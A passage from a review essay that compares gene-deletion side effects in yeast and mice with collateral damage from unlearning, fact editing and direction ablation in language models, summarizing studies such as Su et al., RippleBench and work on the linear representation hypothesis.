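| No duplicate elsewhere in the genome | 2.9 |
| Also present in more complex organisms | 2.7 |
| Known role in several biological processes | 7.4 |

If half of the genes with the fewest effects lacked a duplicate, an odds ratio of 2.9 would mean that about 74% of the genes with the most effects lacked one. A simple explanation is that a duplicate can take over some of the missing gene's work. The largest ratio is harder to interpret because biologists often discover which processes a gene takes part in by deleting it and seeing what goes wrong, so the predictor may partly restate the outcome. The comparison also leaves out the 80% of genes in the middle, where most predictions would have to be made.

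Genetic interactions offer another way to measure how much a cell relies on a gene. Two genes interact when deleting both has a larger or smaller effect than expected from deleting each alone. Turco and colleagues found that biological processes whose genes have many such interactions also tend to show many strong effects from single-gene deletions (rank correlation 0.63). They took this as evidence that processes differ in how well the cell can compensate for a loss. Genes for transport inside the cell and for controlling gene activity had more strong effects than expected from their interactions, probably because more screens happened to test them.

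The correlation of 0.63 is between averages for whole processes. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual genes, so the correlation doesn't show how well interactions would predict the effects of deleting a single gene.

Powell and colleagues measured evolutionary constraint in mice, the degree to which natural selection has kept a gene from changing. For each gene, they counted the variants that alter its protein in 67 wild mice and divided by the number expected without selection. A low ratio suggests that harmful variants have disappeared because the mice carrying them left fewer offspring. The researchers then sorted genes into 100 groups by constraint and took the median share of tests on which each group's knockouts differed from normal mice. Among knockouts that survived normally, the correlation between constraint and this median share was 0.64.

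For single genes, constraint was much less informative. Powell and colleagues used it to predict which knockouts would die before weaning, at least in some cases, and got an AUC of 0.65. For a randomly chosen pair of one deadly and one safe deletion, constraint would rank the deadly one higher 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An older measure of constraint, based on differences between two species of mice, reached 0.59.

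Constraint also reflects only harm that reduces reproduction, so a gene can have low constraint even if its failure does serious damage. The mouse genes Brca1 and Brca2 are among the 9% least constrained, yet harmful variants of the human versions cause hereditary cancers in adults. Selection acts weakly on diseases that appear after people have had their children.

Barbitoff and colleagues looked for properties shared by highly pleiotropic genes in humans and mice, using records of rare single-gene diseases, mouse mutants, and common human traits and diseases. In the rare-disease data, the most pleiotropic quarter of genes had a median of 127 protein partners, compared with 42.5 for genes linked to one trait. The mouse figures were 101 and 45. Highly pleiotropic genes were also active in more tissues, had roles in more biological processes and were under stronger constraint. However, the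 data on common traits showed no significant difference in partner numbers. As in yeast, well-studied genes may simply have more known partners and effects.

The same study suggests that essential genes and pleiotropic genes differ somewhat. Highly pleiotropic genes had roles in more biological processes than essential genes in all four data sets, and fewer protein partners in three of them. Barbitoff and colleagues also found only a weak rank correlation (0.26) between the pleiotropy of human genes and that of their mouse counterparts. Within humans, a gene's pleiotropy in rare diseases had no significant correlation with its pleiotropy in common traits.

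### The same deletion in a different strain

Some disagreement between humans and mice is unsurprising, since they have evolved separately for tens of millions of years. Yeast strains are much more alike. In *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the same 100 genes in two strains whose DNA differs by about 0.5%. The genes make transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes. In the first strain, a typical deletion changed the activity of 37 other genes. Deleting the same gene in the second strain reproduced a median of only 15% of those changes.

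Deletions changed the activity of about the same number of genes on average in both strains, so the strains differed mainly in which genes changed. Deleting the gene CRZ1, for example, changed the activity of 151 genes in the first strain, and only 16 of those also changed in the second. The effects on cell shape were somewhat more consistent. The team measured 184 features of the cells, and a median of 29.8% of those that changed in the first strain also changed in the second.

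Some of this disagreement must come from the cutoffs, because an effect that barely passes in one strain and barely fails in the other counts as unshared. When Liu and colleagues tried other cutoffs, the exact shares changed, but unshared effects remained more common than shared ones.

Effects that appeared in both strains were more closely tied to the deleted gene's normal function than effects that appeared in only one. Of the shared effects, 10.8% were on genes that the deleted transcription factor is known to control directly, compared with 1% of the unshared effects, which is about the rate for genes in general. When the deleted factor normally raises the activity of other genes, the shared effects were mostly decreases, as expected, while the unshared effects were split about equally between increases and decreases. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the unshared effects are ad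 hoc responses to an unfamiliar disturbance. Known direct control is still an incomplete guide to the shared effects, because nearly 90% of them were on other genes.

Galardini, Busby and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, made a broader comparison, testing 3,786 deletions in four yeast strains under 38 conditions. Depending on the strain, an average of 58% to 84% of the growth effects in one strain also appeared in another, but only 9–24% appeared in all four. Errors account for part of the difference between strains. The team remade 16 of the deletions in each strain and estimated error rates of nearly 18% for the standard laboratory strain and below 3% for the other three. The laboratory strain's collection of deletions is old and has probably picked up extra mutations.

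The effects that appeared in all four strains again included those closest to a gene's main function. For example, strains that could not pump out drugs were sensitive to drugs, and strains missing genes for making amino acids had trouble without a supply of amino acids.

A small genetic difference can change which deletions matter. The laboratory strain grows poorly on the sugar maltose because it has faulty versions of the genes that switch on maltose use. Deleting its other maltose genes makes no further difference, but the same deletions badly harm two of the strains that use maltose well. The laboratory strain instead depends on a large set of genes for getting energy by other means, and it grows worse when one of those is deleted. A deletion can also have opposite effects in different strains. In very salty conditions, deleting the gene STE50 made one strain more sensitive and another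 more resistant, and didn't affect the other two.

Galardini and colleagues also found that the genes whose effects varied between strains tended to have more physical and genetic interactions than other genes, even among genes with similar numbers of effects. Deleting a gene with many interactions is therefore more likely to cause damage, and the details of that damage are less likely to be the same in another strain.

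Even cells with the same genes can respond differently to the same deletion. Mattiazzi Usaj, Sahin and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic genetics and single-cell imaging reveal widespread morphological pleiotropy*, photographed an average of 640 cells from each of 5,627 mutant yeast strains to examine four structures that help cells take in and process material from outside. About 1,600 genes affected at least one structure when mutated, and in most of those mutants the defect varied substantially from cell to cell. Cell age and stress contributed to the variation, so no one could have predicted it fully from the gene alone.

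### Different mutations of the same gene

Most of this evidence comes from complete deletions, but many natural mutations only weaken a gene. Mutations that slightly reduce the activity of the human gene SOX9 can cause minor skeletal malformations, while severe ones can also reverse a person's sexual development. Alzoubi, Desouki and Lercher (2018) give this example in *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* (alleles are different versions of one gene) and study the pattern systematically in computer simulations of the chemistry of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*.

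The simulations track how quickly material flows through each chemical reaction in a cell. For each gene, Alzoubi and colleagues lowered the maximum flow through the reactions that depend on it, from normal to zero in steps of half a percent. At each step, they counted how many building blocks, such as amino acids, the cell could no longer make at full speed. They considered 50 building blocks for *E. coli* and 35 for yeast.

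The number of affected building blocks usually rose as the gene's function fell, typically in about a dozen jumps. Suppose, for example, that a reaction normally carries 100 units of flow, and that full production of one building block needs 80 of them while another needs 30. Limiting the flow to 50 units slows production of only the first, while limiting it to 20 slows both. Among genes that contributed to growth, only about 20% in *E. coli* and 8% in yeast affected the same number of building blocks at every level of reduction.

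Many of the side effects came from a few substances that the whole cell uses, such as ATP, which supplies energy to many otherwise unrelated reactions. When the researchers supplied the simulated cells with these substances, 87% of the pleiotropic yeast genes affected fewer building blocks, as did 55% of those in *E. coli*.

In these simulations, removing just one of a gene's functions often did nearly as much damage as deleting the gene, and it spared less of the cell than weakening the gene did. The *E. coli* gene purB makes an enzyme that carries out two reactions, and deleting it affected 18 building blocks. Blocking only one of the reactions affected 16, and blocking only the other affected 10. For genes with several reactions, blocking the single most damaging one accounted for more than 97% of the full deletion's pleiotropy on average. Most of this pleiotropy is vertical, because one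 failure spreads to many traits.

These counts are closer to a worst case than to what a laboratory would observe, because any slowdown of 0.01% or more counted as an effect and the simulated cells could not send material through alternative routes. Allowing rerouting reduced the average number of building blocks that a deletion affected from 10.0 to 4.6 in *E. coli* and from 12.1 to 9.3 in yeast.

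However, a mutation with a stronger effect on its main target does not always have more side effects. Liu and colleagues studied natural variants in about 1,000 offspring of their two yeast strains. Of 385 variants that had arisen recently, 60.5% changed the activity of two or more genes. Only about half of 318 older variants did, even though the older ones explained more of the variation in gene activity. Natural selection may have reduced the older variants' side effects, or it may have eliminated the variants that had the most. Either way, the variants that survived for a long time have unusually few side effects, and selection has not acted on a newly made deletion.

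### Which predictors held up

A protein's position in the network was the weakest predictor of a damaging deletion. Its role in holding the network together added nothing to what its degree, the number of connections it has, already predicted. Degree was predictive mostly because proteins with many connections tend to belong to groups that the cell cannot do without. Degree is still useful when no other information is available, but deletion results for the rest of a protein's group are a better guide.

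Deletion results for members of the same complex have the strongest support as a predictor, since no other kind of data that Fraser and Plotkin tried improved on them. Genetic interactions and evolutionary constraint are also informative, but the strong correlations are between averages, and constraint only modestly predicted the outcome of individual knockouts. The evidence for duplicates is a plausible mechanism and a moderate odds ratio. Turco and colleagues reported each property separately, so their ratios don't show how much knowing that a gene lacks a duplicate improves prediction beyond the other properties.

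The more successful predictors (a partner's deletion, a double deletion and the disappearance of harmful variants from a population) all record what happened when a gene was damaged. In the terms used for language models, they are closer to causal predictors, while a protein's position in a network is closer to a geometric one. None of them has produced a reliable list of a deletion's side effects. Such a list would have to be specific to the strain and to how much of the gene's function is lost. For most genes, only the effects closest to the gene's normal job are likely to be the same in other cases.

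## Does damage follow similarity of subject matter?

A protein's position in a network was a weak predictor of how its loss would affect a yeast cell. For a language model, the closest equivalent to network position is the similarity between the text to be forgotten and the text being tested. A developer who plans to remove knowledge of anthrax might guess that questions about flu are at greater risk than questions about opera. The developer can measure this similarity with almost no effort before changing the model.

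### Why similar text should suffer more

The guess has a mathematical basis in very simple models. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* analyzes linear regression, where the model's prediction for an input x is θ·x, the overlap between x and a vector of parameters θ. Suppose gradient ascent raises the loss on a single example, x_f. The gradient always lies along x_f, so each step adds a multiple of x_f to θ. The total change in θ is c·x_f for some number c, which changes the prediction for another example, x_q, by c(x_f·x_q). Because the loss is the squared error, the average extra loss on x_q, compared with a model retrained without x_f, is roughly proportional to (x_f·x_q)². If all the vectors have length one, the extra loss on an example whose overlap with x_f is 0.5 is about a quarter of that on an example identical to x_f. With an overlap of 0.1, it is about a hundredth.

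A second result is that when unlearning trains a linear classifier on random labels for several forgotten examples at once, the damage to x_q depends on how much of x_q lies in the space those examples span. Training on the retain set at the same time can fully restore the retained examples, but the classifier may still mislabel new inputs that resemble the forget set. When the researchers made an image classifier forget handwritten nines, the digits it represented most like nines likewise lost the most accuracy.

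*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) offers some support from language models. On a question-answering task, its estimate of unlearning difficulty was about 50% higher when the forget and retain data were similar in meaning than when they were not.

The vectors in the mathematical argument are the model's representations, and subject matter is only a stand-in for them. Two texts about different subjects could have overlapping representations, for example because they share the same layout or phrasing.

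### One hundred forget sets

Su and colleagues tested the idea on Wikipedia passages, which they sorted into ten topics by clustering their text embeddings. From each topic they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three methods, which were gradient ascent, UNDIAL, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to treat the forget set as examples of bad answers.

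After each run, they measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and measured the change in accuracy.

| Ring (Llama, gradient ascent) | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 9.3 |
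| Same topic | 3.80 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 2.9 |

Average perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other topics in all six combinations of model and method, but the size of the increase varied widely. On the forget set, gradient ascent multiplied the Qwen model's perplexity by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity by 1.05 to 1.65 across the two models.

The collateral damage ratio makes these results easier to compare. Using the averages in the table, the ratio is log 3.80 ÷ log 5.20, or about 0.81, for the same topic and log 2.42 ÷ log 5.20, or about 0.54, for other topics. These figures are illustrative, because Su and colleagues calculate the ratio for each pair of forget set and test set, and the average of those ratios may differ. They still show that gradient ascent was far from selective, since more than half of its effect (on a logarithmic scale) carried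 over to other topics.

The accuracy results give less support for predicting damage from subject matter. Accuracy fell much less outside the forget set than on it, but the drop was only 0.7 points smaller when the topic also differed. These results come from one model and one method, so the difference between topics could be larger with others.

### Predicting damage from the texts alone

To predict the ratio before unlearning, Su and colleagues calculated 80 features for each pair of forget set and test set. Some describe a single set, such as the length of its passages, the variety of its vocabulary and how similar its passages are to one another. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their centroids and the ratio of their average lengths. They fitted these features with ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum, and with random forests and boosted trees, which both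 combine many decision trees.

The distance between centroids was the strongest single feature. Forget sets whose passages closely resembled one another tended to do more damage. All 80 features come from the texts and the separate embedding model, so they are the same whichever model the developer wants to change, and only the fitted regression reflects how a particular model responds.

Su and colleagues tested the regressions by holding out each of nine topics in turn and keeping a tenth separate. The table shows the results a developer would have got by choosing the regression that did best on the nine topics and using it on the tenth.

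| Model and method | Variation in damage explained, nine topics | Tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 82% | 57% |
| Llama, NPO | 82% | 56% |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen, NPO | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 83% | 87% |

The predictions stayed good for UNDIAL but got much worse for gradient ascent. Their accuracy also depended on the regression method. The 26% figure for gradient ascent on the Qwen model came from boosted trees, which had done as well as random forests on the nine topics but did much worse on the tenth.

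The nine-topic test may have been too easy. Holding out a topic removed its forget sets from the fitting, but the researchers tested every forget set on the same collection of texts. A regression could therefore learn from the other forget sets which texts were easily damaged. The tenth topic was a stricter test, although one topic can't show how well the predictions usually transfer.

The reported rank correlations seem to conflict. For gradient ascent, the best correlation in the main results is 0.93, but in the control comparison with the centroids alone, the full set of features reaches only 0.541 on the Llama model. The 0.93 is the best result across both models and could come from the Qwen model, which may explain part of the gap. But UNDIAL shows a similar gap, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in the main results and 0.591 on the Llama model in the control.

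The higher figures are more consistent with the share of variation explained. If a regression explains 82% of the variation, its predictions must have an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90 with the actual damage, so a rank correlation of only 0.54 would be surprising. Su and colleagues might have averaged the control's results differently, for example by calculating a correlation within each topic, but they do not explain the difference. It is therefore unclear how well the full set ranks cases.

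Within the control, the full set of features reached a correlation of 0.557 for NPO, and the centroids alone reached 0.353. So the distance between centroids provides much of the available information about damage, but the other features add a good deal for NPO and gradient ascent.

### How the method shapes the damage

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how damage changes with distance much more finely than three rings allow. They began with 584 topics from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons and ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions about the articles. For influenza B virus, the closest articles cover other flu viruses, articles ranked between 250 and 500 include one on herd immunity, and those beyond 500 include lists of films. Paid raters could usually tell which of two topics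 was closer to the starting topic when one was near and the other far, but they did no better than chance when both were far.

The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight did the most damage near the target, but their effects on more distant subjects differed. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the target subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set, and TAR also tries to make the model resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. With both of these methods, accuracy stayed well below its original level at every distance.

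Rinberg and colleagues found that ELM's curve was nearly the same on four models, and that the curve for RMU, the method that scrambles activations, was nearly the same on two. They conclude that the curve depends mainly on the method. That may not apply to every method, since Su and colleagues found that gradient ascent had a much larger effect on the Qwen model than on the Llama model.

Similarity can also overestimate the damage to knowledge very close to the target. Accuracy fell much more on the original weapons-related questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying ideas. The new questions may also ask for more general facts, which could explain some of the gap.

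Fact editing also shows how much the method matters. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) edited facts in GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, and looked for damage to about 30,000 others. They compared two measures of distance between facts. One counted links in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between people, places and things. The other used links between facts that the model represented similarly. Distance in the knowledge graph had no consistent relationship with damage. Wang and colleagues report that checking only the facts the model represented most similarly found 90% of the damage with 10% of the computation.

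However, their detailed results support a link between similarity and damage for some editing methods but not others. After 200 closely related edits with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, average perplexity rose by 1.18 on the facts most similar to the edits and fell by 0.80 on facts with no similarity link to them. After 50 scattered edits with ROME, average perplexity rose by 981 on the most similar facts and by 995 on the unlinked ones. Repeated ROME edits had damaged the model so badly that similarity no longer predicted which facts would be damaged.

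### What the 98.7% figure measures

Ko and colleagues studied a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. It gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of their final questions, but they had selected those questions for producing failures. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the questions, giving the highest reward, 10 points, for a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish. They kept only the 1,627 questions that earned all 10 points. They then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, which left 359, and removed near-duplicates to reach 75. Because every question had already produced a failure before it entered the set, a failure rate near 100% was almost guaranteed.

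A second set of questions gives a better idea of how common failures are near the target, because the language model that wrote them had no information about where the unlearned model failed. It wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If a harmful passage described mixing two chemicals, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. None of the original models' answers received the lowest grade. After unlearning, 45.7% of the biology model's answers did. For three models that had unlearned other harmful material with other methods, the share ranged from 31.7% to 75.2%.

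Standard tests missed much of this damage, but not all of it. One of those three models fell from 6.70 to 5.08 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The biology model looked the most intact, falling only from 7.26 to 6.96. Geneticists have the same problem when they test a harmful gene deletion under too few growth conditions and it looks safe.

Ko and colleagues designed their search to find failures on subjects unrelated to the forget set, but they describe the questions it found for the biology model as similar in meaning to those written from keywords. One is about how virology relates to other areas of science. The 98.7% figure is therefore poor evidence that damage appears far from the target, and a similarity measure might have predicted the failures behind it.

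The gaps were also hard to close. The researchers repeated the unlearning of one model with 600 of the failed questions added to the retain set, then searched again. Of the new questions, 87.1% received the lowest grade, rising to 91.7% after two more rounds. These percentages have the same selection problem as the first, but they show that the search could still find weak points after the researchers protected known ones.

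### Same form, different subject

Questions that resemble the forget set in form but not in subject provide clearer evidence of damage far from the target. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model forget the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. One forgotten fact was how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. An example of a same-form question is how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters, and an example of a shared-word question is how deep the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench, is. The researchers also sorted questions on other topics by how closely they related to the disaster. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before unlearning and after three methods.

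| Questions | Original | GradDiff | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer topics | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| More distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Same form | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Shared word | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

After GradDiff, the model kept 38% of its original score on closer topics and 39% on more distant ones, so distance in subject made almost no difference. It kept only 17% on questions in the same form as the forget set. Damage from NPO followed subject matter more closely, with the model keeping 58% of its score on closer topics and 80% on distant ones. RMU most harmed performance on questions that shared a word with the forget set. But under at least one phrasing, the model could still produce 96% of the targeted facts after NPO and all of them after RMU, compared with 16% after GradDiff.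 Some of the apparent selectivity of NPO and RMU may therefore reflect weaker removal.

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found a similar effect when they made models forget particular entities. Of the groups of questions they tested, performance fell most on those with the same sentence structure as the questions in the forget set. Including such questions in the retain set reduced this damage, and it protected performance on other kinds of questions about as well as other retain sets did, or better.

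Form can matter for longer answers too. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They extracted general patterns from the harmful answers in a forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and wrote harmless prompts that used them. After unlearning with RMU, the quality of one model's responses to these prompts fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Its scores on two of three standard tests hardly changed, and its score on the third fell from 39.6 to 31.7.

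You et al. then modified the unlearning to preserve these general patterns. The same model still stopped giving harmful answers, and its response quality stayed at 7.07. This supports the idea that the original unlearning had suppressed the form of the answers along with their content. But the modification failed on a second model, where the rate of harmful answers rose from 17% to 80%.

Shared form might also explain part of the damage that Su and colleagues found on other topics. All their passages came from Wikipedia, so raising the loss on 50 of them could make a model worse at predicting encyclopedic prose on any subject. Their features include text length and vocabulary but don't directly measure sentence structure. Testing this explanation would require passages on the same subjects written in different styles.

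Even a measure of similarity in both form and subject would leave out the material a developer uses to protect the model. Peleg and colleagues repeated GradDiff on the Challenger disaster with new training data, including a retain set that covered nearby topics, similar sentence forms and shared words. The test questions stayed the same and did not appear in the training data. The model's average score on everything it was supposed to keep was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% after the first run and 51.1% before any unlearning. The second run also removed more of the targeted knowledge, leaving 4% of the facts about the disaster recoverable instead of 16%. A predictor based only on the distance between the disaster and the test questions would have predicted the same damage for both runs.

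## What the angle between two directions predicts

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for its internal signals directly instead of using subject matter as a stand-in. They find one direction for the behavior they want to remove and another for an ability they want to keep, then measure the angle between the two. If the angle is close to 90 degrees, deleting the first direction should not affect the second.

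### Concepts as directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) treats a concept as anything about a text that can change while the rest stays the same, such as whether it is in English or French. The paper studies Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. Each word the model can produce has a vector, and the model scores the word by the overlap between that vector and its final activation. If gender has a direction, the vector from "king" to "queen" should point roughly the same way as the vector from "man" to "woman". Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including four pairs of languages, and found a consistent direction for all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added the male-to-female direction to the model's activation after the words "Long live the", the most likely next word changed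 from "king" to "queen".

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists similar results for other concepts, including the sentiment of movie reviews, as well as exceptions. For example, some models represent the months as points around a circle, which needs two dimensions. No single angle describes the damage from deleting one direction in this case, because the deletion flattens the circle onto a line, making some pairs of months indistinguishable while others stay far apart.

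When a concept has a single direction, ablating that direction (projecting it out) can substantially weaken a behavior. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected a direction out of all 80 layers of a model, and the number of responses showing the studied behavior fell from 21 out of 50 to 9. When a random direction was projected out instead, the number was 19.

### The linear case

Let a be the direction for language and b the direction for sentiment, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. Their overlap a·b is then cos θ, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an activation consists only of a sentiment signal of strength s, so that x = sb. Deleting the language direction subtracts the part of x that lies along a:

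x′ = sb − (a·sb)a = sb − s(cos θ)a

The strength of the sentiment signal that remains is the overlap of x′ with b:

b·x′ = s − s(cos θ)(a·b) = s(1 − cos²θ)

At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so 75% of the signal remains. At 80 degrees, 97% remains, and at 90 degrees, all of it does.

Real activations contain many signals at once, so the loss also depends on how strong the deleted signal was. For any activation x, deleting a lowers the reading along b by (a·x)cos θ. Suppose a is language, b is sentiment, and the two directions are 80 degrees apart. If a French review has a language reading of 10 and a sentiment reading of 1, deleting language lowers the sentiment reading by about 1.7, to −0.7, and a mildly positive review looks negative. The 97% figure applies only when the activation lies along b, and deleting a strong signal can do much more harm at the same angle.

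In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are much closer to a right angle than 80 degrees. For models whose activations have 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) calculates that the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be unusual for unrelated directions. But removing a direction with that much overlap would weaken a signal along b by only 0.25%, so a statistically significant overlap can still be too small to matter.

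### Why a right angle is not enough

The formula describes only the immediate effect of deletion on an activation. Later layers are not linear, and they can combine signals whose directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. For example, a model might rate restaurant reviews written in French using two orthogonal directions, one for language and one for sentiment. The language signal is 2 for French text and 0 for English, and the sentiment signal is 3 for a happy customer and −3 for an unhappy one. A later layer multiplies the two signals, so a French review gets a rating of 6 or −6 and an English review gets 0. Deleting the language direction leaves the sentiment signal unchanged, as the formula predicts, but it sets the language signal to 0, so every French review now gets a rating of 0.

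Language models often multiply values in this way. An attention head computes how much one position in a text draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. Changing either vector can change the result, whatever the angle between the directions used to compute them.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that orthogonal directions can also affect each other's strength. They took two orthogonal directions that both influence refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. On 128 requests, they measured the cosine between the model's activation and each direction at every layer, first normally and then while ablating the other direction. Ablating either direction lowered the activation's cosine with the other in the later layers. This happens because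 later layers calculate their contributions from the altered activation, and some of those contributions lie along the other direction, even though the ablation itself removes nothing along it.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activation and the other direction at any layer examined. They found a pair in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that nearly met this standard. Checking it requires ablations, so it is a causal predictor. The experiment with their original directions shows that orthogonal directions can depend on each other, but it doesn't show how often directions for unrelated abilities do, because both of those directions influence the same behavior.

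Even a test for representational independence would not detect the damage in the restaurant example. If the language and sentiment signals are small parts of a much longer activation, deleting one barely changes the cosine between the activation and the other signal's direction. The damage appears in the product of the two signals, which the model might store along an unmeasured third direction. Researchers therefore have to test an ability directly to rule out harm to it.

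Orthogonal signals can also be correlated in the text a model reads. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two orthogonal axes, one recording which verb comes next and the other recording whether it is singular or plural. In the paper's imaginary language, "walk" is always plural and "go" is always singular, so the first axis also reveals whether the verb is singular or plural. Deleting the singular–plural axis removes the right part of the activation but leaves that information available on the verb axis. To remove every trace of it, a developer would also have to delete the verb's identity, which would be collateral damage.

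### Which inner product to use

The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring their overlap. The usual inner product multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, but there are infinitely many others. Park and colleagues point out that training gives no reason to prefer the usual one, because training depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to words. Stretching or skewing all the word vectors, with a compensating change to the final activations, leaves every probability the same.

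The table shows an invented two-dimensional case. The second model is a skewed version of the first, and the two give identical outputs for every text.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Language direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sentiment direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between directions | 90° | 45° |
| Language and sentiment scores | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
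| Scores after deleting language | 0 and 2 | 0 and −1 |

The same deletion does not harm the sentiment score in Model 1 but reverses it in Model 2. The ordinary angle correctly predicts how ordinary projection will change each model's numbers. But it can't show whether a model treats language and sentiment as separate concepts, because the angle differs between the two models even though they treat these concepts identically.

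*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this into a general rule. If rewriting a model's parameters changes a quantity but not what the model computes, that quantity is a property of how the parameters are written, not of the model itself. Angles between an attention head's query vectors are one example, as are angles between its key vectors, because skewing the queries and making a compensating change to the keys preserves the dot products between queries and keys. This change does not affect angles in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, so those angles are easier to interpret.

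Park and colleagues suggest choosing an inner product that fits the meaning of the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because one word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product puts every pair of separable concepts at right angles. Under some further assumptions, Park and colleagues estimate it for two directions u and w as uᵀC⁻¹w, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary.

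In Llama-2, most of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the exceptions mostly made sense. The English-to-French direction overlapped strongly with the French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions, whereas the ordinary inner product showed little overlap. The ordinary inner product also showed large overlaps between the direction from common to rare words and many concepts that should be separable from it. It still captured some of the structure, which Park and colleagues had not expected. The contrast was sharper in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which searched a model's word vectors for interpretable features and found meaningful ones only after rescaling the vectors to match the causal inner product.

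Critics doubt that the right angles mean much. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues note that the rescaling can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal, and that the theory covers only a model's last layer, while researchers often delete directions from earlier ones. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial data, controlling which concepts depended on one another. When the models had enough dimensions, they tended to learn nearly orthogonal directions whether or not the concepts were related. A near-right angle is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent, while a large cosine is more informative because it rarely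 occurs by chance.

### How well the cosine predicts effects

Some experiments find that directions with a large cosine have related effects. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied why Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, sometimes declines to answer. It found one direction for ambiguous questions and another for questions the model doesn't know enough to answer. The two directions overlap, and subtracting the first also made the model decline less often when it lacked knowledge.

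The relationship is weaker across larger sets of cases. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared directions for the same concept found in text and in images, and tested whether adding a direction from one medium would influence what a model generated in the other. Across 63 combinations of model, concept and group of layers, the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.38 with success and a Pearson correlation of 0.22. The latter means that a straight-line prediction from the cosine would explain about 5% of the variation. In the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, directions with cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 had no effect on behavior in one model. The study also found a case where a direction from one set of questions worked on another set, even though that set's own direction was not aligned with it.

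These last two studies added directions instead of deleting them, so they are only indirect evidence about removal. Part of the difficulty may be that a concept has more than one plausible direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for the same concept while holding side effects constant. The direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it. A researcher could therefore measure different angles between language and sentiment depending on how they found the directions.

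### Facts with similar keys

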